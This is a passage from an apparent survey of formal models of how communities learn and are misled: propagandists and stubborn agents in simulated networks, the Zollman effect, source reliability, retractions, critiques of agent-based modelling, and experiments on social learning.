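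In *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks*, Kainz, Sulik and colleagues (2026) kept the number of propagandists at one and varied how much the other agents talked about him. He joined 49 ordinary agents who gossiped about one another's honesty. He always lied, gave himself away about a tenth of the time, and tried to persuade everyone that he was honest. He praised himself to audiences of five or six, about twice the usual size, and privately flattered dishonest agents so that they would speak well of him.

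In small-world networks, other agents often rated the propagandist's honesty above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its true value was 0. An equally dishonest agent who didn't use his tactics typically got about 0.4. Ordinary agents preferred to talk about those they already heard a lot about, so they kept talking about him, and his power came largely from this attention. When they chose whom to discuss at random, his rating fell to about 0.1, though he was just as central in the network. In small-world networks, his rating fell even if only a quarter of the agents did this, and those who kept their old habits also judged him more accurately.

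### When more propagandists win fewer converts

A larger group of propagandists can even convert fewer people than a smaller one if people listen only to opinions close to their own. Hegselmann (2014), in *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders*, placed 50 ordinary agents at evenly spaced opinions between 0 and 1 and added between 1 and 50 radicals who always held the opinion 0.9. He counted how many ordinary agents ended up at 0.9. For some bounds of confidence (how close an opinion must be for an agent to listen to it), the number of converts declined slightly as radicals were added. For others, a few radicals converted nobody and a larger group converted everyone, but a still larger group converted fewer.

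A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the bound is 0.2, the radicals stay at 0.9, Jill starts at 0.72 and Ian at 0.55. Jill can hear both Ian and the radicals, but Ian can hear only Jill. With one radical, Jill stays at about 0.72 in the first round while Ian rises to 0.64. She gradually brings him within range of the radical, and both end up at 0.9. With ten radicals, Jill moves to 0.86 in a single round, too quickly to bring Ian along. He is at 0.64 and can no longer hear her, so he stays there.

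Hegselmann points out that ten radicals are equivalent to one charismatic leader whom everyone counts ten times. He and Krause later treated radicals, leaders and other constant signals together in *Opinion dynamics under the influence of radical groups, charismatic leaders*. The 2014 results come from only one run per setting, and Hegselmann had not yet checked whether they depend on the number of radicals or on the ratio of radicals to ordinary agents.

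Glass and Glass (2020), in *Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics*, modeled competition between stubborn groups and found many cases in which a group did best with an intermediate size and an opinion between the center and the extremes. Small changes in the model's settings could also switch all the ordinary agents from one stubborn group to the other. A threshold measured in one community may therefore not hold in another that differs only slightly.

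### Position and persistence

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi (2009), in *Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks*, studied "forceful" agents, who often influence the people they meet without changing their own minds, but who do listen occasionally. The truth is the average of everyone's starting opinion. Honest agents who average in pairs would find it exactly. With forceful agents, the community still reaches a consensus, but some people's starting opinions count for too much. Acemoglu and colleagues prove a limit on how far the expected weights can be from equal:

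distance from equal weights ≤ F / (n × g)

Here F is the total influence of the forceful agents and n is the number of people. The spectral gap, g, is larger when information mixes faster through the network. If F stays fixed and g doesn't shrink towards zero as the community grows, the distortion disappears. So no fixed number of forceful agents is enough in a large, well-connected society if each directly influences only a limited number of people.

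A forceful agent's effect on the consensus can depend on whom he influences, even when nothing else changes. Acemoglu and colleagues describe six people in two clusters of three, with one link between the clusters. If a forceful agent influences someone across that link, each member of his own cluster gets about 21% of the weight in the final consensus, and each member of the other cluster gets 12.5%. If his cluster starts with opinion 0 and the other with opinion 1, the expected consensus is 0.375 instead of 0.5. If he influences someone in his own cluster instead, the weight he gains comes only from that person, so the expected consensus remains 0.5.

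Rajabi and colleagues also found that communities gave in sooner when the four conspirators were more central, with a correlation of −0.42 in small-world networks and −0.19 in networks with a few highly connected hubs. Communities held out longer when they were less connected, as measured by a longer average path between two members. This suggests that being well connected makes a community more vulnerable, although Rajabi and colleagues conclude that it protects a community.

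This is consistent with Acemoglu and colleagues' findings, because a forceful agent in a well-connected network hears moderate opinions and eventually absorbs some of them. A conspirator who never listens keeps his opinion, so extra links only spread it faster. Kainz and colleagues' propagandist likewise needed to reach most of the network. In ring networks, his reputation collapsed if he took part in too few conversations, because the agents he seldom reached shared information with each other without him.

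A stubborn opponent can keep a propagandist from winning over the whole community, but opinions may then never settle. *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) shows that when stubborn agents hold different opinions, the others keep changing their minds and never reach a consensus. The stubborn agents' positions in the network affect how these opinions change.

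Persistence also determines whether the harm outlasts the propaganda. In the calculation with α = 0.1, the remaining error halves about every seven rounds once the stubborn agent stops communicating. In the pure averaging model, the community never regains the accuracy it lost. A bandit community that has abandoned B doesn't recover either, so a brief campaign can do permanent damage there.

### Errors that need no propagandist

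Sometimes misinformation persists without any propagandists. In Niu (2026), *Network imitation sustains misinformation despite a corrective factual field*, each person is pulled towards the facts, her original opinion and her neighbours' opinions. The pull of the facts is stronger than that of her original opinion, so on her own she would almost always come to favour the facts. Niu proves that if people in a ring imitate one another strongly enough, some of them can still get stuck in error. The overall fit with the facts, original opinions and neighbours would be better if everyone favoured the facts, but every small change from the stuck state makes that fit worse.

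Niu constructed the starting opinions to produce this result, and the pattern can become unstable if opinions vary in one more dimension. The proof therefore shows that such errors are possible, not that they are common. But because they are possible, a persistent false belief is not in itself evidence of a propagandist.

*Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* (Malhotra, 2026) also leaves out propagandists. It treats trust as a shared resource that credible information repairs and misinformation damages. For a given division of attention, trust settles at repair / (repair + harm), where repair is the strength of credible information's effect multiplied by the attention it gets, and harm is the same product for misinformation. As in the calculation with α and w, the outcome depends on the balance between two influences, and neither influence depends on how many people exert it.

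### Changing a convention

The best-known percentages come from research on committed minorities, groups that stick to an alternative whatever everyone else does. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite theoretical work by Xie and colleagues (2011) in which a committed 10% could flip a majority, and an experiment by Centola and colleagues (2018) in which it took about 25% to reverse an established consensus. The experiment concerned social conventions, where people want to do what others do.

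Conventions can have tipping points. Suppose people in a large group meet in random pairs, and each uses whichever of two words most of her last eleven partners used. A committed minority of 20% hardly converts anyone. Above about 24%, each convert makes the next conversion more likely, until everyone has switched. The tipping point depends on how many partners people remember, so no single percentage applies even to conventions. If they remember only their last five, it falls to about 17%.

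Winning people over to a new word is easier than defeating evidence because nothing outside the group makes the old word right. Once most people use the new one, switching is the sensible choice. But if B is the better treatment, patients who receive it do better no matter how many doctors favour A, and doctors who still use B can see that. Similarly, Lewandowsky and colleagues think the steady temperature record kept their scientists from ever reversing their consensus, even when contrarians sent half of the messages.

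The 25% figure is more relevant when people care mostly about agreeing. Weatherall and O'Connor's strongly conformist agents were close to playing a coordination game, so a committed minority might tip them much as it would tip a convention.

Creating doubt may take far fewer people than reversing a consensus. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Koehler in which a single dissenting opinion was enough to make people less confident that the scientific evidence could guide policy. A company that only wants to delay a regulation may need only that much doubt, so an experiment on how many people it takes to reverse a consensus could badly underestimate the company's chances.

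### Finding the threshold for a particular community

The threshold depends on whether the propagandists want to cause a delay, lasting doubt or a complete reversal. For any of these goals, measuring their influence is more useful than counting them. In the averaging model with evidence, researchers who know T and S can measure that influence with two observations. The value at which opinion settles gives the ratio of α to w, and the speed at which it settles gives their sum.

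For example, suppose opinion settles 80% of the way from S to T and covers half the remaining distance to that point every six months. If one round is a month, α + w is about 0.11, so α is about 0.09 and w about 0.02. For opinion to settle 90% of the way, the community would have to either cut the propagandists' weight by a little more than half or more than double the weight on evidence.

Such an estimate would fail if people stopped gathering evidence as they changed their minds, or if they learned to discount the propagandists. Researchers would have to check for both and find out whether the propagandists reach everyone directly or control one of the few links between groups.

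An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers could give groups of people a bandit problem and plant confederates who argue for the worse action. Some groups would have one confederate who sends ten messages, and others would have ten who send one each. The averaging model predicts the same harm in both, but people may find ten confederates more convincing than one, much as Asch's participants conformed more to three people than to two. Repeating the comparison in groups of different sizes would show whether the number of confederates or their share matters. In half of the groups, participants would get to test both actions throughout, whatever they believed. If confederates could permanently mislead only the other half, the community's best protection would be to keep some people testing both actions.

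## Should learners communicate and trust more, or less?

More contact between people who disagree can help them reach agreement and get closer to the truth, but it does not always do so. Zollman (2012) showed this in *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus*, which used two models to test the common assumption that talking achieves both. The views in the earlier sections also support conflicting advice. Honest researchers working on a hard problem do better with fewer links between them, but more links make it easier to outweigh a biased colleague. Distrust can split an honest community, but a community with unlimited trust can be misled by anyone selling a product.

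### How large is the Zollman effect?

In Zollman's original setting, B succeeds 50.1% of the time and each test has 1,000 trials. Ten agents reach the correct consensus about 89% of the time in a complete network, where they all share their results with each other, and about 97% of the time in a cycle, where each agent shares only with two neighbors. The cycle also does better than the complete network in the 2010 version.

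Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with easier problems, different test sizes and up to 100 agents, running each setting at least 10,000 times. The last column below gives the cycle's advantage with ten agents, and the middle columns show why it disappears. About half the agents start by testing B, so in the first round everyone in a complete network judges B on roughly five pooled tests.

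| B's success rate | Chance that one test favours A | Chance that five pooled tests favour A | Advantage of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | 44% | about 8 points |
| 51% | 25% | 8% | under 2 points |
| 52.5% | 5% | 0.02% | none |

In the hardest case, pooling barely improves the evidence and exposes every learner to the same unlucky results. At 52.5%, the pooled evidence is almost never misleading, so learners have little need for the protection of a sparse network.

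Larger communities also have less to gain, because they pool more data. With 100 agents and B at 50.1%, complete networks succeeded in 99.12% of runs and cycles in 100%, but complete networks took 20 rounds on average and cycles took 1,977. If an average of one in ten agents in the cycle still performed A during the extra rounds, it would take about 22,000 more rounds for the cycle's slightly higher success rate to make up for the delay.

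Fewer links slowed these honest learners, but Rosenstock and colleagues never found that they reduced accuracy. The gain in accuracy from having fewer links was larger when tests were smaller. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd to advise researchers to share less data precisely when good data are scarce, and they think there are better solutions.

### Keeping somebody on the other option

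A sparse network helps because somebody keeps testing B while the others doubt it, but other mechanisms can have the same effect. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many mechanisms that improve group decisions work by keeping several solutions under consideration until the group agrees. They include people's reluctance to change what they are doing, errors in communication and sparse networks. The diversity has to be temporary, because a community that never agrees doesn't benefit from having found the answer.

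Zollman's 2010 simulations show how two of these mechanisms can interfere with each other. Zollman changed the network and also gave agents firmer starting beliefs by raising the starting values of α and β. When these values could reach several thousand, the ranking of the networks reversed. Stubborn agents in a complete network no longer gave up B too early, and they received enough evidence to agree in the end. Those in a cycle often received too little evidence to change their minds within 10,000 rounds.

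Agents can also explore on purpose. Rosenstock and colleagues describe a model by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which eight agents usually take the action that has done best so far but occasionally try the other one. Cycles did better than complete networks when agents explored 5% of the time, but worse when they explored 35% of the time. If all eight favour A, the chance that at least one of them tries B in a given round is about 34% at the lower rate and 97% at the higher one. Once new evidence about B is almost guaranteed, sharing it with everyone is an advantage. However, exploring puts the explorer at a disadvantage while benefiting everyone, so people left to themselves may do too little of it.

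Another solution is to require a minimum amount of data before anyone abandons an option. In the first section's example, two agents have credence 0.60 and B succeeds 60% of the time. If they share ten-trial tests, there is a 13% chance that both give up B after one round. If each has to complete 100 trials first, that chance falls to about 0.2%, and they can still share all their results.

### Can bias and distrust help?

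If slowing agreement helps, some apparent faults in reasoning might help too. Zollman lists two examples in the survey of the field. In Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor's model, agents have confirmation bias, so they are less likely to accept results that conflict with their beliefs. Moderate bias often improved group learning, but a stronger form harmed it. In Fazelpour and Steel's model of mixed groups, agents can trust members of their own demographic group more than outsiders. Mild distrust in a mixed group slows the acceptance of early results, which a uniform group may accept too readily.

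The four medical researchers from the first section show how both could work. Dana gave up the new treatment because she fully trusted both failed tests, her own and Carla's. If she ignores Carla's result, she stays at 0.56. If she moves half as far as she would with full trust, she ends at 0.51 and runs another test. But Ben, who prefers the old treatment, would be just as slow to accept good news about the new one.

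This need not contradict O'Connor and Weatherall's finding that distrust splits communities, because the two kinds of distrust behave differently. Learners who mildly distrust another group still learn from its evidence, and their distrust need not grow as beliefs move apart. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, distrust grows with disagreement until one side ignores the other's evidence. So a community can benefit from people who are slow to change their minds, as long as evidence can still persuade them.

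Encouraging even useful biases is risky. Zollman's survey finds that diversity of opinion has little value on easy problems, that all these mechanisms delay consensus, and that some are particularly likely to cause polarisation. These mechanisms also help little when nobody is gathering new evidence. In *A minimalistic model of bias, polarization and misinformation in social networks*, each agent receives one signal at the start and then only passes signals on, so there are no experiments for an agent to keep going by rejecting unwelcome signals. Requiring a minimum amount of data, or having a few agents explore deliberately, would provide the same benefit as bias without asking anyone to ignore good evidence.

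### Evidence, opinions and verdicts

Models also give different results about communication because modellers define it differently. Assaad's *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* compares three kinds of communication under the same conditions. Ten agents each received one piece of evidence per round for 100 rounds, and each piece pointed to the truth with a probability between 51% and 90%. Depending on the version, they then shared the evidence itself, averaged their credences with their neighbours', or gave a yes-or-no verdict that listeners treated as another piece of evidence. A fourth version of each group did not communicate.

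When agents interpreted evidence correctly, sharing it worked best, followed by averaging. Exchanging verdicts generally did worse than not communicating, and it was the only method that led agents to agree on the falsehood. If evidence is right 60% of the time and an agent's eight neighbours all say no, their verdicts divide her odds by about 26 in one round, while one favourable piece of evidence multiplies them by 1.5. She then says no too, and her neighbours count that as further evidence.

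The Zollman effect didn't appear here because the agents kept receiving evidence whatever they believed. This suggests that the main argument for limiting the flow of evidence doesn't apply to real cases where people would keep learning about an option after most of them had rejected it.

Assaad also gave agents small biases in how they read evidence. Averaging then worked best, and sharing weak evidence was worse than not communicating. Each agent's bias shifted her log-odds by a fixed amount, between −0.1 and 0.1, with every piece of evidence. If evidence is right 60% of the time, an average piece moves an unbiased agent's log-odds by 0.08 towards the truth, so about one agent in ten has a bias strong enough to move her towards the falsehood instead. If it is right 51% of the time, the average move is less than 0.001, and nearly half of the agents drift towards the falsehood. More evidence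 moves these agents there faster. Averaging lets opposite biases cancel, though it would not help if everyone had the same bias.

Researchers who understand a method should therefore share their data, and groups whose members misread data in different ways may also gain from comparing conclusions. Reporting only a verdict is a poor substitute for sharing data or comparing conclusions.

### More links, but between whom?

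Outside contacts can relieve the pressure to conform within a clique, but they do little for groups that distrust each other. O'Connor and Weatherall (2019), in *False Beliefs and the Social Structure of Science*, add that new links can help distrustful groups if people have some reason to trust their new neighbours. Someone who wants to reunite a community therefore has to find out whether conformity or distrust is dividing it.

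More links help when one researcher is biased, because they dilute her results, but the balance calculation from the section on biased members suggests that the benefit depends on how much she exaggerates. Suppose there are ten honest agents, B succeeds 55% of the time and A 50%, and her results show A succeeding 60% of the time. In a complete network, all ten spend about 10% of their time on A. In a ring, she reaches only two of them directly, but they hear from nobody else who is testing A, so they spend almost all their time on it. That is about 20% of the honest agents' total time, twice as much as in the complete network.

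But if her results show A succeeding 70% of the time, the complete network loses 30% of its time, while the ring still loses 20% because the other eight never hear her. A sparse network concentrates the harm on a few people, while a dense one spreads it more thinly over everyone. Large exaggerations like this are also the easiest to detect, so a dense network may still be the better choice if its members check one another's data.

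Sparse links among scientists also prolong debate, which can give a propagandist more time to mislead the public. But links from scientists to policymakers need not be sparse. A community could let its research teams work separately for a while and still make all their results available to the public.

### Whom should a learner believe?

A learner who knows nothing about her sources could assume that they are right somewhat more often than not. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) explain in *Knowledge through social networks* that a learner can misjudge how good her evidence is and still reach the truth, as long as she is right about which side each piece supports and the pieces are independent. If her sources are right 75% of the time and she assumes 66%, she needs about 1.7 times as much evidence to become as confident as she would with the correct figure.

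The assumption fails when too many sources argue for the wrong side. Suppose honest sources are right 66% of the time, propagandists always assert the falsehood, and all sources speak independently and equally often. Most verdicts will be wrong once propagandists make up more than about 24% of the sources. A learner who trusts everyone equally would then become more certain of the falsehood with every round.

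Jill could instead judge a source by how plausible its conclusions seem to her. In a model by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable source tells the truth and an unreliable one answers at random. Suppose Jill's credence in a claim is 0.10 and she is 70% sure that a source is reliable. If the source asserts the claim, her credence rises to 0.39, but her confidence in the source falls to 32%. If her credence had started at 0.90, her confidence in the source would have risen to 81%. A source that knows nothing can therefore gain her trust by telling her what she already believes.

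*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares this model with Olsson's, which underlies Laputa. An important difference is that Bovens and Hartmann treat unreliable sources as uninformative rather than systematically wrong, so however little Jill trusts a source, its testimony never makes her more confident of the opposite. This removes the mechanism that Olsson thinks causes polarisation in Laputa, though Jill may still come to ignore people who are right.

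Hahn and colleagues tested Olsson's version in small-world networks of 30, 60 and 90 agents. Some agents adjusted their trust in a source according to what it said, and others always assumed that sources were right 66% of the time. Each agent had a "shadow" that received the same evidence from the world but never communicated, so the researchers could isolate the effect of communication. They counted a community as polarised if at least one agent was more than 99.9% sure that the claim was true and at least one was more than 99.9% sure that it was false.

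Adjusting trust made little difference to accuracy, but it made polarisation more common. Shadows with fixed trust never polarised, while shadows that adjusted their trust sometimes did. Communication increased polarisation among both kinds of agent. The two causes could also reinforce each other, and their combined effect was worse in larger networks, even though each agent had the same number of neighbours. The agents in these simulations honestly reported what they believed, so there were no liars to detect by judging sources by their conclusions. Judging sources this way might be more useful in a community with liars, but it would also lead agents to trust liars who told them what they already believed.

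A third approach is to record how often each source has been right, as developers of a pregnancy test compare its results with what happens later. This requires many past claims whose truth is now known. A source that guesses at random has a 17% chance of being right about at least seven of ten claims, while a source that is right 66% of the time has only a 54% chance. A hundred claims are enough to tell the two apart well, since the guesser has a 7% chance of being right about at least 58 of them and the better source has a 96% chance. But a new field or a one-off question, such as whether a particular suspect committed a murder, may have no record at all.

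The table lists these two approaches alongside checking a source's data and checking its funding, both of which came up in connection with industry.

| Judge a source by | What a learner needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Its conclusions | Only her own beliefs | Honest people with different views stop listening to each other, and flatterers gain trust |
| The statistics of its results | Plenty of data and a sound standard for comparison | Small exaggerations look like luck, unusual but honest methods look like bias, and each selected result is genuine |
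| Its track record | Many past claims that she can now check | New questions have no record, and a source can be accurate until it has a reason not to be |
| Its funding | Complete disclosure | Undeclared ties escape notice, sound research gets rejected, and unfunded researchers may have learned a favoured method |

For researchers, the statistics of the results are probably the best guide, because they do not depend on who is right about the disputed question. A policymaker without the training to check them needs someone else to do so. Funding is most useful as a reason to look more closely, since it does not show whether a particular result is correct.

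Learners also have to decide how far to trust themselves. Aron Vallinder and Olsson used Laputa to study this and found that agents sometimes benefited from overestimating the reliability of their own inquiries, but rarely from overestimating the reliability of others. A little overconfidence may keep repeated opinions from swaying an agent, much as firm starting beliefs protect her from an unlucky test.

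### Larger studies, retractions and warnings

Larger or pooled studies are the most widely useful remedy modellers have tested. They weaken the Zollman effect and give a propagandist fewer spurious results to select. But size reduces only errors due to chance. Palmer's very large study of stomach biopsies still misled people because the same unsuitable stain affected every sample. A community that funds one large study should therefore also fund another that uses a different method.

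Retractions usually spread less widely than the errors they correct. Zollman's survey describes a model by LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor that explains this without assuming that people prefer falsehoods. In the model, a new claim can interest anyone, but only people who have heard it have a reason to accept the correction and pass it on.

Suppose that only people who have heard a false claim take up its correction, and that each of them tells two others chosen at random. If 40% of the community has heard the claim, an average of 0.8 of the two will pass the correction on, so a single correction reaches about five believers before it dies out. If 80% have heard the claim, the average is 1.6 and the correction spreads at first. Corrections therefore spread best after the claim has done most of its harm. Friends of believers are more likely than strangers to have heard the claim, which would help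 somewhat. A journal could avoid the problem by notifying everyone who downloaded or cited the original paper, instead of relying on readers to pass the correction on.

It may be better to warn people before they encounter misinformation. Toby Pilditch and colleagues simulated such warnings, often called inoculation, in large networks of Bayesian agents. The warnings helped agents reject misinformation, but only if enough agents received them early, before like-minded groups had consolidated their beliefs. In *Large networks of rational agents form persistent echo chambers*, such groups form and persist even though the agents have perfect memories and always say what they believe.

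The model of selective sharing gives another reason to warn people early. The policymaker in the earlier example starts with a credence of 0.25 and consults five of 20 scientists. If somebody warns her at once and she ignores the propagandist, she reaches 0.87 in three average rounds. If the warning comes after two rounds of propaganda and she ignores only his later reports, she needs more than seven further rounds to reach the same credence. Each round of propaganda therefore takes about two rounds of honest evidence to undo. A late warning would work much better if she also discounted his earlier reports.

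A general warning to be suspicious could make her doubt the scientists too. If she gave their results half their proper weight, her beliefs would change half as fast. Pilditch and colleagues found that warnings did not necessarily make agents reject more true messages. Still, a warning about a specific tactic, such as reporting only the unfavourable studies, gives people less reason to distrust everyone.

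Most of these remedies let people share all their evidence. Cutting links between people is worth considering mainly when the question is hard, the community is small, and nobody can arrange larger tests or get someone to keep working on the unpopular option.

| Threat | Communication | Trust | Most promising remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck on a hard question | Fewer links can help, but slow learning | Trust honest colleagues fully | Larger tests, and people who keep testing both options |
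| Pressure to conform | Avoid dominant hubs, and give cliques more outside contacts | Give extra weight to people who dissent under pressure | Occasional independent experiments |
| Copying other people's choices | Share the evidence behind a choice | Discount choices that may themselves be copies | Record private judgements before discussion |
| Distrust between honest groups | More links alone do not help | Judge data separately from conclusions | Reviewers whom both sides trust |
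| A biased researcher | More links among honest researchers usually help | Check whether results fit other people's data | Comparison of large data sets, and independent funding |
| Selected results passed to the public | More links from scientists to policymakers | Ask how many results are missing | Larger studies, a public register and early warnings |
| A false claim that has already spread | Contact everyone who received it | Reconsider earlier reports from the same source | Direct notice of retractions |

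## Do the models describe real communities?

Most of the advice in the last section is based on simulations, so its value depends on how closely the simulated agents resemble people. Philosophers disagree about how close the resemblance must be for us to learn from a model. Economists and psychologists have tested some of the models' assumptions on volunteers, with mixed results.

### What changes when the assumptions change

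In *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, Frey and Šešelja argue that models like Zollman's are so far useful only for exploring ideas, and that philosophers have been too quick to draw lessons about real science from them. For example, Zollman suggested that ulcer research might have gone better if fewer people had heard of Palmer's study, and other philosophers cited the simulations as a reason to think that full communication among scientists does harm.

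Rosenstock and colleagues had already shown that the Zollman effect fades when the numbers in the model change. Frey and Šešelja changed its rules instead. They started from the 2010 version, in which both actions are uncertain and each test has 1,000 trials, and made four changes:

- **Changing success rates.** The better theory starts with a success rate of 50% and the worse one with 49.9%. Every 100 rounds, the first moves a thousandth of the remaining distance towards 100%, and the second moves a thousandth of the way towards 0%.
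- **Criticism.** When a scientist hears that the rival theory has done better than she expected, she improves her own work. This moves her theory's success rate another step in the direction it was already going.
- **Inertia.** A scientist switches only after the rival has looked better for ten rounds.
- **A margin.** The rival counts as better only if its estimated success rate is higher by at least 0.1.

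Frey and Šešelja applied the first change throughout and switched the others on and off. Each scenario had 10,000 runs of up to 100,000 rounds, with 4 to 11 scientists. Every community eventually finds the better theory because the gap between the theories keeps growing, so they measured how long this took. The ring beat the complete network only when scientists had neither inertia nor a margin. In a companion paper, *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* (2018), Frey and Šešelja call the effect of connectedness "highly context-dependent".

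The margin is a large change for such a hard problem, because the true gap starts at 0.001 and does not reach 0.1 until about round 10,400. A test of 1,000 trials is almost never off by as much as 0.1, so once scientists have a fair amount of data on both theories, bad luck will hardly ever make them switch. The result therefore supports the point that missing links help only when nothing else keeps people working on the unpopular option, and it doesn't refute Zollman's explanation of why dense networks fail.

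Frey and Šešelja also tested whether wide sharing of results explains why ulcer researchers abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. Researchers pursued both the bacterial and the acid hypotheses from 1900 or earlier until the 1950s, agreed on stomach acid until the 1980s, and accepted the bacterial theory by the mid-1990s. The mistaken consensus lasted for about a third of the period. In the model, a wrong consensus occurred but took up less than a third of the time in 21,705 of 309,932 runs with a ring (7%), and in 1,802 of 310,010 runs with a complete network (0.6%). Frey and Šešelja conclude that wide sharing was probably not the cause, and suspect a lack of criticism or caution instead.

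The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. A ring is about twelve times as likely as a complete network to produce a history of this shape, which is a reason to doubt that ulcer researchers formed a complete network. But Zollman's claim was about what would have happened if the same researchers had shared less. Frey and Šešelja's unfiltered runs mostly support that claim, since complete networks usually spent longer on the wrong theory. Palmer's mistake also came from an unsuitable stain, whereas misleading results in both models come from chance. Frey and Šešelja describe their analysis as a first step and list several things they have yet to match to the historical case, including community size.

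### When a possibility is worth knowing

Modellers often reply that they only want to show how something could happen. Frey and Šešelja think this defence is too easy, and illustrate the problem with a caricature from Paul Pfleiderer. A model that leaves out liver disease, drunk driving and lost jobs could "establish" that people do best by drinking whenever they are awake. The model describes a possible world, but we can't use it to learn what alcohol does in the real one.

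The philosophers Conor Mayo-Wilson and Kevin Zollman defend simulations by comparing them to thought experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science*, they hold that a model doesn't always need to be checked against data if it is meant to show that something is theoretically possible, and that a plausible argument or a simplified historical case may be enough.

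Both sides seem right about different claims. A single sound model of an information cascade, however artificial, is enough to refute the claim that sensible, honest people who learn from one another will always reach the truth, because that claim allows no exceptions. But "scientists should share less" ranks two ways of organising research, and a ranking that reverses when scientists become a little more cautious is a poor basis for advice. The claim that 8% of a community can mislead the rest needs even more support, since someone has to measure the quantities it depends on.

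The PolyGraphs project, which runs simulations of this kind, relies on the first sort of argument. Its paper *Ignorance in Social Networks* compares perfectly rational agents to the frictionless planes of physics. It argues that if a community of such agents stays ignorant for a long time, then at least some ignorance has a cause other than people's psychological failings. Such a result shows only that ignorance does not require these failings, not how much real ignorance comes from the way communities are organised.

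In *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, Šešelja (2022) takes a milder position than the 2018 papers. Šešelja argues that a new and highly simplified model shows only that one thing could cause another under some unknown conditions, which later models and experiments can identify. For the claim that too much communication makes scientists drop the better theory, Šešelja lists three conditions so far: the question is difficult, nothing else keeps both theories in play, and work on one theory reveals nothing about its rival.

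The last of these conditions probably fails quite often, because someone working on one theory may find a result that only the other can explain. Borg and colleagues built a model in which scientists discover arguments that attack or defend rival theories, so research on one theory also teaches them about the others. More links helped in a variety of settings in this model, partly because poorly connected scientists never heard about the problems with their own theory. Someone deciding how much a particular field should share would learn more from checking Šešelja's conditions one by one than from a general statement that sharing can do harm.

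### The tobacco model and the historical record

Weatherall and colleagues call their model of the tobacco strategy a "how-potentially" model, meaning that it is realistic enough to explore processes that could really occur. They reject the view that it only shows how something could possibly happen. Historians have shown that the tobacco industry used such tactics, and researchers can use the model to study what difference the tactics would make.

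The documents show that companies promoted selected results, and the simulations show that selected results can mislead someone who treats them as ordinary results and reads few others. To conclude that the strategy could have worked on actual policymakers, one also has to assume that they read and reasoned in roughly this way, which neither the documents nor the simulations establish. Some of Enke's participants did ignore selection, so the assumption is reasonable for part of the public. "Potentially" therefore seems a fair description, though the support for it comes partly from psychology.

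It is harder to show that the strategy delayed regulation. Suppose propaganda kept politicians in doubt until 1965, but smoking was so popular that no government would have restricted it before 1970, whatever politicians believed. Without the propaganda, they would have known the truth sooner, but the law would still have come in 1970. The model cannot rule this out, because it represents beliefs rather than laws and leaves out every other cause of delay. Weatherall and colleagues don't claim that the causes they model were the only ones.

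Frey and Šešelja's complaint about fragile results has less force here than against the Zollman effect, which is a difference of a few percentage points between two networks that both usually succeed. A biased sample misleads people who take it to be representative almost regardless of a model's details, though details such as the size of the tests determine how much.

Historians could supply some of the missing numbers. They could list the studies of smoking and cancer available in 1954, with their sizes and results, and mark the ones that the industry's pamphlet cited. A modeller could then calculate how much doubt the pamphlet should have caused in a doctor who had also read a few of the other studies, and compare the result with opinion surveys of doctors from the period, if enough surveys survive.

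### Do people reason, or follow the majority?

Several experiments have tested how people learn from their neighbours' opinions. Each participant gets a private clue about which of two answers is right. Everyone then guesses repeatedly, seeing their neighbours' latest guesses each time. A participant could use Bayesian reasoning to draw inferences from those guesses, or adopt the majority view.

A small example shows how following the majority and reasoning from the network can lead to different guesses. Seven people each have a clue about whether A or B is true, and each clue is right two times in three. Jill sees the guesses of Ian and Kay. Kay sees only Jill's. Ian sees Jill's and those of four other people, who see only his. Jill, Ian and Kay first guess A, and then Ian switches to B. If Jill follows the majority, counting herself, she has two guesses for A and one for B, so she stays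 with A, and nothing she sees later will change her mind. If she knows who sees whom and thinks it through, she will realise that Ian would have switched only if all four of the people she can't see had guessed B. The clues then favour B by four to three, so she should switch too.

In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (2020), Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri ran experiments of this type, in groups of seven, with 665 people in Indian villages and 350 university students in Mexico. They estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students reasoned as Bayesians, while the rest followed the majority. So one population could learn much better than another on the same network. But the estimate sorts everyone into one of two types, and does not show that either describes people well.

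In a similar experiment, reported in *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks* (2020), Grimm and Mengel varied how much participants knew about the network. This affected how often they guessed correctly, which should not happen if people just combine the opinions they see. That simple rule still matched more individual decisions than Bayesian reasoning did, but each model correctly predicted only about 25–30% of the beliefs on which groups agreed. Participants gave less weight to neighbours whose information overlapped, though more crudely than a Bayesian would.

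Agranov, Gillen and Persitz also found that neither kind of model could match what people did in their laboratory networks, even after allowing for random mistakes and extra weight on one's own opinion. Participants reacted too little to information and imitated others too little. Group size may also matter. Zollman mentions an experiment by Choi, Gale and Kariv with networks of only three people, whose behaviour was largely consistent with Bayesian reasoning.

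The bandit models assume that agents give a neighbour's result the same weight as their own. *Belief revision in a micro-social network* reports an experiment, set in a political scenario, that casts some doubt on this. Participants could tell dependent sources from independent ones, but they treated others' beliefs as much weaker evidence than their own experience. If people also discount others' test results, they will behave like the mildly distrustful learners in the previous section, and the models will overestimate how fast a dense community gives up on B. This evidence is indirect because participants learned about other people's beliefs rather than their data.

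Fewer links can also help people for a reason unrelated to testing B. In *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019), participants guessed one after another, each seeing some of the earlier guesses. Later participants were more accurate when the network was sparse. The proposed explanation is that people treat earlier guesses as independent even when they are copies. In the cascade example, two guesses of A justify odds of 4 to 1, and seven more copied guesses add nothing. Someone who counts all nine as separate clues arrives at odds of 512 to 1. Perfectly rational people would not make this mistake, but for people who do, a sparse network reduces the error by giving them fewer copies to count.

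### Do well-connected people have too much influence?

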